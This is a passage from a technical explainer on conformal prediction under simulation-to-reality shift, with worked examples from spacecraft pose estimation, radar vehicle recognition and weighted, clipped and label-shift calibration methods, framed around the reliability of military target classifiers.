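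The comparison also fails in other respects. Tango is a single object of known shape, with no rubble or smoke around it and no crew trying to hide it. The photographs were also taken in a laboratory meant to imitate space. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024) adds images taken in orbit, but only 25 of them have labels. Combat should be harder in these respects. But pose estimation is more easily disrupted than classification, and glare that ruins an estimate of a tank's orientation may leave it recognisable as a tank. The percentages below therefore do not transfer directly to a target classifier.

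### Coverage falls as simulated accuracy rises

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained several pose estimators on the renderings alone. Each starts from a standard network pretrained on everyday photographs. The simpler versions train only a small "head" that turns the network's features into a pose. The better versions also retrain the network's last stage.

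Dolgov calibrated each estimator on 1,000 fresh renderings at α = 0.1. For orientation, the nonconformity score is the angle, from 0 to 180 degrees, of the rotation that would take the predicted orientation to the true one. The prediction set is a cone containing every orientation within a fixed angle of the prediction. For position, the score is the error in metres and the set is a sphere. The table gives the results for orientation, with ranges over three training runs.

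| Training | Mean error, renderings | Mean error, sunlamp | Cone half-angle | Coverage, renderings | Coverage, lightbox | Coverage, sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only, 4,000 images | 95° | 117° | 161–164° | 89–92% | 85–87% | 83–85% |
| Head only, 28,000 images, richer features | 59° | 114° | 124–135° | 89–92% | 64–72% | 53–65% |
| Last stage retrained, 28,000 images | 18° | 88° | 26–31° | 89–90% | 21–27% | 9–13% |
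| The same, with randomly altered images | 18° | 84° | 28–33° | 91% | 33–38% | 13–15% |

On new renderings, every estimator's coverage stayed within a few percentage points of the intended 90 percent. On photographs, the two with a retrained last stage covered only 9 to 15 percent of the true orientations under the sunlamp and 21 to 38 percent in the lightbox. Without altered images, the position spheres did little better, covering 14 to 18 percent of the true positions under the sunlamp and 33 to 35 percent in the lightbox.

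From the first row to the third, the estimators become more accurate on both renderings and sunlamp photographs, but their sunlamp coverage drops from about 84 percent to about 10. This happens because the cone's width depends only on errors on renderings, which shrank much faster than the real errors did. A developer who looked only at simulated results would see error fall fivefold while coverage stayed at 90 percent, and would have no reason to suspect a problem. The weakest estimator's coverage stays high on sunlamp because its cone contains about four-fifths of all possible orientations, which makes the cone useless for navigation. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (SAR means search and rescue), Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues report the extreme case, a robot whose terrain classifier kept its coverage on real images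 only by returning every class.

With labelled photographs, the developer could reset the threshold and make the guarantee valid again, but the estimator's output would still be worthless. To cover 90 percent of sunlamp orientations, the cone would have to widen to about 160 degrees, and it would then contain 78 percent of all orientations.

These are weak estimators. An 84-degree error is not far from the average of about 126 degrees for random guessing, while the best competition entries listed in *FastPose-ViT* (2025) err by about 3 degrees on each set of photographs. Dolgov presents the estimator as a diagnostic baseline and does not recommend it for flight. The exact percentages are specific to this model, but any model that improves faster in simulation than in reality will also have prediction sets that are too small.

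Altering the rendered images, as in the last row, is a common precaution, but it relies on a guess about how the simulator is wrong. Dolgov randomly changed brightness, contrast and blur and added soft patches of glare, hoping to prepare the network for harsh light. Coverage rose by about ten points under the lightbox's diffuse light but barely changed under the sunlamp's harsh light. By Dolgov's measurements, the altered renderings resembled neither set of photographs well, but they were closer to the lightbox set.

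Averages over all distances also hide large differences in coverage between near and far targets. On sunlamp photographs, the position sphere of the estimator trained without altered images covered 58 percent of the nearest fifth of targets and 0.1 percent of the farthest fifth. The estimator's predicted distance hardly rose with the true distance, so it placed far targets much too close. On renderings, the same spheres covered 93 percent of the nearest fifth and 81 percent of the farthest, which gave little indication of how large the gap would be on sunlamp photographs.

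### Why adapting the network leaves coverage low

Unlabelled photographs are easier to get than labelled ones, and a developer can use them to adapt the network. Dolgov tried a method that needs little computation. Some layers of the network rescale their signals using averages and spreads recorded during training. Dolgov recomputed these figures for the last stage from half of each set of photographs, without labels, and tested the network on the other half.

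The orientation error fell for all six retrained estimators, by an average of 5 degrees in the lightbox and 9 degrees under the sunlamp. Coverage rose to only 24–40 percent in the lightbox and 11–20 percent under the sunlamp.

Coverage did not recover because the threshold was still about 30 degrees, the figure that suited errors on renderings. Cutting an error from 90 degrees to 80 improves the average but leaves the true value outside the cone. In one estimator, the mean sunlamp error fell by 8 degrees while coverage slipped from 11.7 to 11.6 percent. Adaptation alone would restore the guarantee only if it brought 90 percent of the errors on photographs under the old threshold, which means making the network about as accurate on photographs as it had been on renderings.

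Adapting the network also changes the score function, so the developer would have to recalibrate. Recalibrating on renderings gives a guarantee only for renderings.

### Flagged failures and silent ones

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, tested a far more accurate estimator on the same photographs. Their network, trained only on renderings, marks 11 known points of the spacecraft in each image and gives each point a confidence. They multiply each point's confidence by the distance in pixels between its marked and true positions, and take the largest of the 11 products as the image's score. The score is highest when the network marks a point far from its true position with high confidence.

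A threshold τ on this score puts a disc around each marked point, with a radius equal to τ divided by the network's confidence. The prediction set contains every pose that places all 11 points inside their discs.

With calibration on renderings and a target of 90 percent, coverage was 80.4 percent on lightbox photographs and 66.0 percent on sunlamp photographs. These figures are much better than Dolgov's, but coverage depends heavily on the target. At a target of 80 percent, it was 31.2 percent on lightbox photographs and 10.6 percent on sunlamp photographs.

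Sometimes no pose fits all the discs. The prediction set is then empty, and the system can reject its own estimate. If the set is not empty but leaves out the true pose, nothing in the output reveals the error, which Chenni and colleagues call a silent failure. At the 90 percent target, 15.9 percent of sunlamp photographs gave an empty set and 18.1 percent a silent failure. In a weapon, an operator could review the cases with empty sets, but the silent failures would pass as good estimates.

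The share of failures that are silent depends on how the prediction set is designed. Dolgov's cones always contain the predicted orientation, so they can never be empty, and every miss in that study was silent. The retrained estimators failed this way on at least 85 percent of the sunlamp photographs. A target classifier of the kind described earlier can fail visibly or silently. It returns an empty set when no class clears the threshold, but it fails silently when it returns "tank" for a bus.

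Developers can also count empty prediction sets, without labels, as a sign that exchangeability has failed. An empty set always misses the truth, so under exchangeability at most a share α of sets can be empty on average. In Chenni and colleagues' results, the share exceeded α at every coverage target from 70 to 90 percent, on both sets of photographs. But the excess can be small. On lightbox photographs at α = 0.1, only 11.6 percent of prediction sets were empty, while another 8.0 percent missed the truth without being empty.

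At a target of 95 percent, however, calibration on renderings was sufficient, with coverage of 96.6 percent in the lightbox and 96.8 percent under the sunlamp. Moving from 90 to 95 percent raised the threshold enough to cover almost another third of all sunlamp photographs. A few large errors among the renderings could have this effect, since the highest scores set the threshold when α is small.

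This result does not show that simulated calibration is safe for strict targets. More than 3 percent of the photographs still scored above that threshold, so it would be far too low for a 99 percent target, and it is unknown whether a stricter calibration would have raised it enough. The developer also could not have known from the renderings that the 95 percent target would hold and the 90 percent target would not.

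### Calibrating on translated images

Images from the field have no labels, so Chenni and colleagues take simulated images, which have correct labels, and make them look real. They train an image-translation network on renderings and unlabelled photographs to give the renderings the noise, glare and dark surfaces of photographs. The satellite's pose depends on geometry and not on surface appearance, so the original label is still correct if translation leaves the outline and the marked points in place. They then compute the scores on the translated images and set the threshold from those scores, without changing the pose estimator.

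The experiments used two image-translation networks: CycleGAN, which works on the image as a whole, and DUNIT, which treats the object separately from its background. Coverage differed by at most half a percentage point between them, so the table gives only the CycleGAN results. All figures are percentages of real photographs.

| Target coverage | Photographs | Renderings: covered | Renderings: empty | Renderings: silent | Translated: covered | Translated: empty | Translated: silent |
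|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | lightbox | 80.4 | 11.6 | 8.0 | 93.6 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 90 | sunlamp | 66.0 | 15.9 | 18.1 | 92.9 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 80 | lightbox | 31.2 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 92.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 80 | sunlamp | 10.6 | 48.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| 70 | lightbox | 10.4 | 46.1 | 43.5 | 92.1 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| 70 | sunlamp | 1.5 | 72.4 | 26.0 | 87.9 | 9.0 | 3.1 |

At the 90 percent target, translated calibration gave coverage of 92 to 94 percent with either network, and silent failures never exceeded 3.3 percent.

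Only the threshold changed, so all of this improvement comes from raising it, which also widens the regions. On two sample photographs at the 90 percent target, the median disc radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. Chenni and colleagues also derive a single pose estimate by averaging poses sampled from inside the discs. This estimate got worse as the discs grew, with median position error rising from 2.6 to 11.8 centimetres in the lightbox and from 4.2 to 11.8 centimetres under the sunlamp. At the 70 percent target, the discs were smaller and accuracy was about the same as with plain renderings, while coverage was still near 90 percent. Chenni and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate target.

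Changing the target has little effect on the coverage achieved. In the lightbox, coverage fell only from 93.6 to 92.1 percent as the target fell from 90 to 70. At a target of 95 percent, coverage was slightly too low in both settings, at 94.5 percent in the lightbox and 93.7 percent under the sunlamp. Chenni and colleagues suspect that most photographs score far below the thresholds set with translated images, while a small group on which the network fails badly scores above all of them. If so, the translated images do not reproduce the worst real failures, which matter most to someone who wants an error rate of 1 percent or less. At the 95 percent target, plain renderings even gave higher coverage than translated ones, so their threshold must have been higher.

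Chenni and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. Translated images are only approximately exchangeable with real ones. How much coverage could be lost depends on the distance between the score distributions of the translated and real images, which nobody can measure without labelled photographs. Because only the scores affect coverage, a translated image doesn't need to look perfect, and a convincing appearance is little evidence that coverage will hold.

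The test conditions were also favorable, because the translation networks learned from photographs in the same sets later used as test images. The European Space Agency (ESA) notes on its pose-estimation competition page that developers would not normally have such images before a mission. An army might have plenty of drone footage once fighting has begun, but it would need footage matching the light, weather and sensors of the next engagement.

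Keeping the original label after translation may also be riskier for target recognition than for pose estimation. If a translation network smooths away the detail that separates one armoured vehicle from another, the image no longer matches its label and the calibration scores don't measure errors on that class. Chenni and colleagues could inspect outlines and antenna positions, but a developer with many similar vehicle types would have to check the distinguishing features of each.

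### Letting the model label field images

Pseudo-calibration instead keeps the real images and guesses the labels. The developer runs the classifier on unlabelled field images, treats its top prediction for each as the true label, and computes the conformal threshold from these pseudo-labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) prove a lower bound on the resulting coverage in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. The US Army Research Office partly funded the work.

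Their score uses the margin, which is the classifier's raw output for the true class minus its highest raw output for any other class. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The score is minus the margin. The bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − L − Kε.

L is the average loss on simulated images. An image's loss is 1 if its margin is zero or less, 0 if its margin is at least one, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. K limits how fast the margin can change as the image changes. The shift margin ε is an assumed upper limit on how far the images of each class move, on average, between simulator and field. With α = 0.1, L = 0.05 and Kε = 0.10, the bound guarantees 75 percent coverage.

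The proof uses the fact that the classifier's top answer always has the lowest score of any class. Field images are exchangeable with one another, so by the rank argument the set contains the top answer for a new field image with probability at least 1 − α. The set can miss the true class only if it misses the top answer or the top answer is wrong. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α minus the classifier's error rate in the field. That error rate is unknown, but it is no larger than the average loss in the field, which exceeds the loss in simulation by at most Kε.

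This argument allows the relation between image and label to change, but it assumes no label shift, though Siahkali and colleagues note that an extra term in the bound can account for one. It also requires a value for ε. Unlabelled images can give a lower bound on the shift within classes, because the simulated and real images as a whole can't be further apart than they are within each class on average. They can't give an upper bound, because two classes could swap images without changing the overall collection.

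Plain pseudo-calibration also has a weakness that changing ε cannot fix. With this score, a finite threshold never admits a second class, so each set contains either the top answer or nothing, and coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy in the field. The share of non-empty sets stays at about 1 − α however inaccurate the classifier becomes, so counting empty sets would not show that it had got worse.

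Siahkali and colleagues tested the method on artificially corrupted handwritten digits and small everyday photographs, with a coverage target of 80 percent. On mildly corrupted digits, calibration on clean images covered 72 percent and pseudo-calibration 78 percent. On heavily corrupted digits, they covered 24 and 33 percent. About 80 percent of the pseudo-calibrated sets there still named a class, so close to half of all images got a set that left out the true class without being empty. On a harder collection with 100 classes, pseudo-calibration did worse than calibration on clean images, covering 42 percent against 75 at the mildest corruption, because the classifier's own answers were so often wrong.

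Their improved version replaces the pseudo-label with a random class wherever the classifier is uncertain. Random labels usually fit badly, which raises the scores and therefore the threshold. The developer chooses the cut-off for "uncertain" using labelled simulated data. Siahkali and colleagues prove that this version's coverage is never lower than the plain version's, but they don't prove that it reaches the target. On the 100-class images with mild corruption, coverage was 93 percent and the sets averaged 15 classes, compared with about 6 when calibrating on true field labels. On the heavily corrupted digits, coverage was still only 53 percent. The experiments show how the method behaves as a classifier deteriorates, but none of the images came from a simulator or a military sensor, so how well it would work on a rendered tank remains unknown.

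### Radar images of military vehicles

The closest military counterpart to SPEED+ uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from echoes that a moving aircraft collects. ("Synthetic" refers to the antenna, not to simulation.) *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes this set of paired images, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. The public part has 1,345 pairs covering ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. Each pair has a real radar image, from a collection more than 20 years old, and a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle.

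The makers matched the simulated and measured images as closely as they could. Radar at this wavelength, about 3 centimetres, responds to small surfaces, so they used photographs of the measured vehicles to set the doors and hatches of the computer models in the same positions. The remaining differences come mostly from the ground, which the simulation treats as flat, rough and empty, and from small imperfections such as dents and dirt. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes visible differences in the strength of the background and its speckle. The makers report that, despite their matching, a network trained only on the simulated images lost a great deal of accuracy on the measured ones.

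Better training methods have since recovered much of that loss, but only when the computer models of the targets match the real vehicles. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) reached about 90 percent accuracy in automatic target recognition (ATR) on the original synthetic aperture radar (SAR) data after training on simulation alone. Accuracy fell to 49 percent on measured images in which the targets were not exactly aligned with the simulated ones and the T-72 and BMP-2 no longer matched their computer models. It fell to 66 percent when the researchers also shifted the training images at random. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes the original data's close match as unlikely in real operations, where a vehicle may differ considerably from the model used in training. In *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on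 Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025) imitated poor intelligence about a target by adding random errors to the corners of its computer model, and studied the effect on recognition performance.

No published study appears to report coverage on the SAMPLE data after calibration on its simulated half. *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024) comes nearest. It produces prediction sets for radar targets but uses a small amount of measured data for training and calibration. The missing experiment would take little work, and the standard test split has 539 pairs, enough to estimate a coverage near 90 percent to within about 2.5 points.

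A classifier's accuracy on measured images can limit the coverage of its conformal sets. Suppose a classifier gives the true class a softmax output well above one half on more than 90 percent of held-out simulated images. Calibrating on those images for 90 percent coverage then produces a threshold above one half. At most one class can exceed that threshold, so each set contains either the top answer or nothing, and coverage on measured images cannot exceed accuracy on them. If that accuracy were 49 to 66 percent, the sets would cover at most that share of measured images, well below the 90 percent target.

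## Reweighting simulated data to match deployment

If the same kinds of case occur in combat as in the simulator but in different proportions, the developer can keep the simulated data and count some cases more heavily than others. Pollsters do the same when they have interviewed too few young people. Weighted conformal prediction, developed by Tibshirani and colleagues, does this without losing the finite-sample guarantee, assuming covariate shift.

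### The weighted threshold

Each calibration case i gets the weight w(x_i), the likelihood ratio of its input. The new case gets the weight w(x). Its score is unknown, so the procedure places its weight at a score of infinity. Dividing by the total turns the weights into shares of mass that add up to one:

- calibration case i has mass w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)), located at its own score;
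- the new case has mass w(x) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)), located at infinity.

The threshold is the smallest score with at least 1−α of the mass at or below it. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary threshold. Otherwise it can vary between images because w(x) varies.

The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Suppose we mix 1,000 simulated cases with one field case and don't know which is which. Under exchangeability, each has a 1/1,001 chance of being the field case. Under covariate shift, if case i is the field case, the joint density is the product of all 1,001 simulated densities times w(x_i). This factor is w(x_i) alone only because the probability of the answer given the input is the same in simulation and the field. The product is the same for every i, so it cancels, and the probability that case i is the field case is w(x_i) divided by the sum of all the weights. The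 field case's score is therefore a random draw from the weighted scores, and it is at or below their 1−α quantile with probability at least 1−α. Moving the field case's weight to infinity can only raise the threshold, so the guarantee still holds.

If every weight is off by the same factor, the result doesn't change, because the factor cancels when the weights are normalized. However, the method gives no useful upper limit on coverage, because a single case with a large weight can raise the threshold enough to push coverage far above the target.

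On the wind-tunnel data, where the shift had cut coverage to 82.2 percent, the correct weights brought it back to 90.8 percent.

### A shortage of dusk scenes

Suppose 30 of a developer's 3,000 simulated cases, or 1 percent, are dusk scenes and the rest are in daylight, but half of the scenes at the front will be at dusk. Each dusk case gets a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and each daylight case gets 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505. The 30 dusk cases then have a total weight of 1,500, as do the 2,970 daylight cases, which matches the even split at the front.

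A new dusk image brings the total weight to 3,050, and its own share, 50/3,050 or 1.64 percent, is placed at infinity. With α = 0.1, up to another 8.36 percent of the weight may lie above the threshold. Each dusk calibration case also has 1.64 percent, so if the dusk cases have the highest scores, five of them fit above the threshold. The threshold is then the sixth-highest score among the 30 dusk cases, and it determines the prediction sets for half of the images at the front.

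If the target error rate α is below 1.64 percent, the mass at infinity alone exceeds α, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set for every dusk image contains every class. Since the weights of the n calibration cases add up to about n, a finite threshold for an input of weight w requires about w(1−α)/α calibration cases. For dusk scenes that is 4,950 cases at a target of 1 percent and 49,950 at 0.1 percent, compared with 99 and 999 without a shift.

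A developer who controls the simulator can more simply render as many dusk scenes as daylight ones, so that every weight is 1. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) compares the two approaches for software that detects attacks on computer networks. Against a coverage target of 95 percent, weighting raised coverage from about 84 to about 90 percent, and generating new calibration data from the altered distribution did better. Weighting is still useful when simulated cases are hard to produce, or when the mix of scenes at the front changes faster than the developer can rerun the simulator.

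The developer could also set a separate threshold for dusk, which would be valid for any mix of dusk and daylight. But with 30 dusk cases, that threshold is infinite for any target below 1/31, or 3.2 percent.

### What 3,000 weighted cases are worth

A common measure of the data left after weighting is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the dusk example it is 3,000²/75,758, or about 119. Tibshirani and colleagues checked this formula on the wind-tunnel data. Coverage varied more between trials with weights than it had without a shift. When they ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only as many calibration cases as the formula gave, coverage varied almost exactly as much as it had with weights.

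The formula ignores where the model makes its errors, which also affects how much coverage varies. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that for large n the coverage of a particular weighted threshold varies around its target with variance

[α²K² + (1−2α)M] / n.

K² is the average squared weight over simulated cases, which is 25.25 in the example. M is the average weight over deployment cases, counting a case's weight as zero if the set covers it. If the sets miss dusk and daylight scenes equally often, the standard deviation is 2.8 percentage points, the same as with 119 ordinary cases. If every miss is at dusk, it is 3.8 points, the same as with about 63 ordinary cases. Dusk scenes are likely to be harder, so 119 is probably too optimistic.

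To get a stated confidence that one particular threshold is good enough, Pournaderi computes the weighted threshold for a coverage of 1−α+γ instead of 1−α. The margin γ comes from a short argument. If the threshold covers too little, it must lie below a fixed quantile of the deployment scores, and that can happen only if an average of n independent, bounded terms lands well above its expected value. A standard inequality limits the chance of this. If no weight exceeds B, a threshold computed without the margin has a true miss rate above α+γ with probability at most

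exp( −nγ² / (2Bα(1−α) + (8/3)Bγ) ).

A sharper version replaces B in the leading term with the average weight over the share α of deployment where weights are highest. This changes little in the dusk example, because dusk makes up half of deployment and the average is also 50. For α = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, γ is 10.5 points, which is more than α, so the procedure returns every class. With 10,000 cases, γ would be 5.4 points.

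A large weight matters much less when the input is also rare in deployment. Pournaderi gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05 percent of the calibration distribution and about 1 percent of deployment. Ambulances could be such a subgroup. Its weight is 21, but the average weight over the 5 percent of deployment with the largest weights is only 5.2. With 3,000 cases and α = 0.05, γ is then about 2.3 points, so the developer can compute the threshold for a miss rate of 2.7 percent.

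Rejection sampling can also give a bound with a stated confidence. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 13* (2024) describes it for weights with a known maximum B. The developer keeps each calibration case with probability w/B, where w is the case's weight, and discards the rest. In the dusk example, this keeps all 30 dusk cases and about 30 of the daylight ones. These 60 cases are independent draws from the deployment distribution, so the ordinary binomial bound applies. For α = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the bound allows one of the 60 scores to exceed the threshold. The resulting threshold is usable, unlike the weighted one. Rejection sampling does worse in the ambulance example because it keeps only about 143 cases and allows two of them, or 1.4 percent, to exceed the threshold. Pournaderi also points out that the method is random, so two analysts with the same data can get different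 thresholds.

The same sampling works for whole engagements. If none of 3,000 simulated engagements fails, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is 0.10 percent for the simulator's own mix of scenes. For the mix with half the scenes at dusk, only about 60 runs count, and the bound rises to 4.9 percent.

No other method of setting a single threshold can avoid this loss entirely. Pournaderi proves that for any such method and a large enough n, there is some distribution of scores for which, with probability at least one quarter, coverage is off target by at least 0.18·√(α(1−α)K²/n). This minimum error shrinks only as the effective sample size, n/K², grows. In the dusk example it is about half a percentage point.

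### Estimating the weights from unlabelled images

In the dusk example, the developer knew both mixes. For drone images described by their pixels, nobody knows the likelihood ratio, but the developer can estimate it without labels. Tibshirani and colleagues train a second classifier to tell simulated inputs from field inputs. If it gives an input probability p of coming from the field, the estimated weight is the odds p/(1−p). By Bayes' rule, the true odds equal the likelihood ratio times a constant, which cancels when the weights are normalized. An image with p = 0.8 has odds of 4 and one with p = 0.2 has odds of 0.25, so the first counts 16 times as much.

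On the wind-tunnel data, weights estimated with logistic regression and with random forests, a more flexible method, each gave an average coverage of 91.0 percent. The test was easy, with five input variables and a shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even so, the random forests sometimes gave much longer intervals. They also estimated the probability of "field" as exactly 1 in about 2 percent of cases, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

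If the weights are wrong for the real deployment, the coverage guarantee still holds for the distribution those weights imply. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), which studies models that predict the outcomes of a robot's actions, calls this distribution a surrogate target. Real coverage can fall below the guaranteed level by at most the total variation distance between the surrogate and real distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.

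Suppose the estimated weights describe a front with 40 percent dusk scenes when the true figure is 50. The distance between this surrogate and the real deployment is then 10 points. If the sets miss 28 percent of dusk scenes and 8 percent of daylight ones, the actual loss of coverage is only 2 points, because moving a tenth of the cases from daylight to dusk changes the miss rate by a tenth of the difference. Pournaderi proves more generally that errors in the weights matter only to the extent that they are related to the scores. The developer cannot measure the loss, because the calibration data and estimated weights would be the same if the surrogate were the real deployment.

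In simulations with five input variables, Pournaderi found that logistic regression of the right form estimated the ratio well enough for a guarantee at α = 0.05, while a kernel method, which assumes no particular form, did not. An image has thousands of pixels, and no one knows the right form for the difference between rendered images and those from an infrared camera.

If the shift comes from new planning software and not from new scenery, the developer may not have to estimate the ratio. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* notes that the developer can then compute it from the known structure of the policy, which determines how often the system takes each action in a given situation.

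### When the classifier is too accurate

If a classifier can tell simulated images from field images almost perfectly, the two sets hardly overlap, and reweighting can do little to make the simulated set match the field set. A more accurate classifier therefore does not necessarily give better weights.

The usual measure of such a classifier is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random field image as more field-like than a random simulated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the dusk example, the best possible classifier that sees only the light conditions has an AUROC of about 0.75, even though one of the weights is 50. Overlap is complete in this example because the simulator produces both kinds of scene.

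Now suppose the classifier gives every rendered image a field probability of 0.001 and every real one 0.999. The 1,000 calibration images then have a total weight of about 1, while the new image has a weight of 999. Nearly all the mass is at infinity, so every set contains every class. These sets are useless, but they don't overstate what the calibration data can support. Some versions of the method, including the one Pournaderi analyses, leave out the new case's mass. Because the 1,000 calibration weights are equal, those versions would return the ordinary threshold, as if there were no shift.

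In practice the weights are seldom equal. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* attributes weighting's failure to reach the 95 percent target to poor overlap. Calibration and test inputs were almost separable, so nearly all the weight fell on a few calibration cases, and which cases these were depended on the random seed.

Argüello Ron and colleagues tried weighting on a search-and-rescue robot. They calibrated its terrain classifier on rendered images of a disaster arena and tested it on photographs of the same arena built for real. They used a second classifier to distinguish simulated images from field images, based on six numbers per image, the average and spread of red, green and blue. Its AUROC was 0.999, so colour alone separated renderings from photographs almost perfectly.

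The fitted weights of the calibration images ranged from 0.037 to 0.403, with a median of 0.066. True weights average 1 over simulated inputs when overlap holds, so these low values are another warning. It is only a rough one, because the scale of the fitted weights also depends on how many images of each kind the classifier was trained on.

Both plain and weighted conformal prediction returned all five classes for every test image, at target error rates of 5, 10 and 20 percent. Argüello Ron and colleagues trace this result to the terrain classifier's scores rather than to the weights. Their nonconformity score adds up the classifier's probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one. This classifier puts almost all its probability on a single class, so the sum is close to 1 whether its top answer is right or wrong. Of 16,673 calibration scores, 87 percent were within one ten-millionth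 of 1. The threshold was therefore 1, which admits every class.

The plain method also returned every class on new renderings, where there was no shift. No weights in the fitted range could have helped. Giving every low-scoring case the largest weight and every high-scoring case the smallest would have put only about 61 percent of the mass on the low scores, but the loosest target required 80 percent. Softening the classifier's probabilities before scoring spread the scores out. At a 90 percent target, the unweighted sets then averaged about four of the five classes and covered 86 percent of renderings and 93 percent of photographs.

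The experiment therefore can't show whether weighting would have corrected the shift. Weighting was unlikely to work with an AUROC of 0.999, but a developer who sees prediction sets containing every class should check the scores before drawing conclusions about overlap.

### Weighting by conditions instead of pixels

A simulator's developer knows the conditions behind every image, such as the light, the range and the vehicle type. Tibshirani and colleagues observe that if only the mix of these conditions has changed, the likelihood ratio of the images reduces to the likelihood ratio of the conditions. The dusk example works this way. The developer needs to know how often each condition occurs in the simulation and in the field, and flight logs may supply the field frequencies.

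Reweighting by condition assumes that rendered and real images have the same distribution within each condition. In the spacecraft tests, distances to the target were similar in renderings and photographs, so weighting by distance would have changed little. Chenni and colleagues explain that coverage fell because the network makes larger errors on real images without becoming less confident.

Weighting by conditions thus keeps overlap between simulated and deployment data that may be missing in the pixels, but it ignores sensor noise. A compromise is to weight by the features that a trained network computes from each image, which is how the methods below were tested on photographs. These features are not guaranteed to keep the relevant information and discard the rest.

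### Limiting the weights or avoiding them

If a few very large weights cause most of the trouble, the developer can cap them. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, replace every weight above a limit B with B and prove that this lowers coverage by at most the average amount by which weights exceed B over simulated inputs. That amount equals one minus the average clipped weight, so a developer can estimate it without labels and add it to the coverage target. Wang and Goel also fit the clipped weights directly, because weights fitted without a limit tend to be far too high where there are many field images and few simulated ones.

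Clipping helps when the under-represented inputs are a small part of deployment. In the ambulance example, a limit of 5 reduces coverage by 0.8 points, which is an acceptable loss. In the dusk example, a limit of 10 reduces coverage by 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, or 40 points, which is too much, because dusk scenes make up half of deployment.

Wang and Goel tested the method on photographs of 182 species from automatic wildlife cameras, with a target coverage of 80 percent. In each of 30 trials, they calibrated on 20 camera locations and tested on 20 others. Coverage was clearly below the target with ordinary conformal prediction, but averaged close to it with both ordinary and clipped weighting. Coverage varied least with clipping, but clipping limits of 40 and 80 were too loose and left coverage well below the target.

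*Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating the likelihood ratio w as a separate step. It learns a threshold h(x) that varies with the image, by minimising a loss that pulls h towards the right quantile of the scores plus a penalty that pulls a multiple of h, βh, towards w. The average of (βh−w)² over simulated inputs is β² times the average of h², minus 2β times the average of wh, plus a constant that doesn't affect the minimisation. The average of wh over simulated inputs equals the average of h over field inputs, so the penalty can be minimised without knowing w, using only unlabelled simulated and field images.

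Pulling h towards w improves coverage because, at the minimum of the loss, no small change to h can reduce the loss. For a change in the direction of w, this condition means that coverage in simulation, weighted by w, equals the target, and this weighted coverage is the same as coverage in the field. With finite data some error remains, including a term for how poorly the chosen family of functions can approximate w.

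Joshi and colleagues tested this on microscope images of cells from 51 laboratory experiments, which differ in lighting and cell appearance. The task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. A network trained on 37 experiments supplied the scores, and each of the other 14 stood in for deployment in turn. With a target of 90 percent, coverage was off by an average of 5.4 points with ordinary conformal prediction. Ordinary weighting cut that error by only about a quarter, to 4.0 points, while the new method cut it to 1.6 with sets that were no larger.

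These results are encouraging for a change of camera or laboratory. However, both tests compare real images with other real images, and the difference between rendered images and real sensor images may well be larger.

### When the mix of targets changes

Weights can also correct label shift, a change in the class frequencies alone. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, use weights w(y), the frequency of class y in the field divided by its frequency in simulation. Here, unlike in covariate shift, the new image's weight is unknown because its class is unknown. The procedure therefore tries each class in turn, as Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe. To decide whether "tank" belongs in the set, it places the weight for "tank" at infinity, computes the threshold and checks the score for "tank" against it.

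If the weights are correct, coverage is at least 1−α. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove only that coverage with estimated weights reaches the target as the data used to estimate them grow without limit. They tested the method on wine-quality data, changing the shares of three classes from 10, 40 and 50 percent to 40, 50 and 10 percent. Correct weights brought coverage close to the target. Estimated weights did slightly worse, but still clearly better than no correction.

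Estimating the weights requires only the classifier's error rates in simulation and its predictions on unlabelled field images. Suppose the simulator renders equal numbers of tanks and buses, and the classifier recognises 90 percent of the tanks but mislabels 20 percent of the buses as tanks. In the field, it labels 25 percent of vehicles as tanks. If t is the true share of tanks, then 0.9t + 0.2(1−t) = 0.25, so t is about 7 percent. The weights are about 0.07/0.5 = 0.14 for tanks and 0.93/0.5 = 1.86 for buses. With more classes, the same calculation becomes a system of linear equations.

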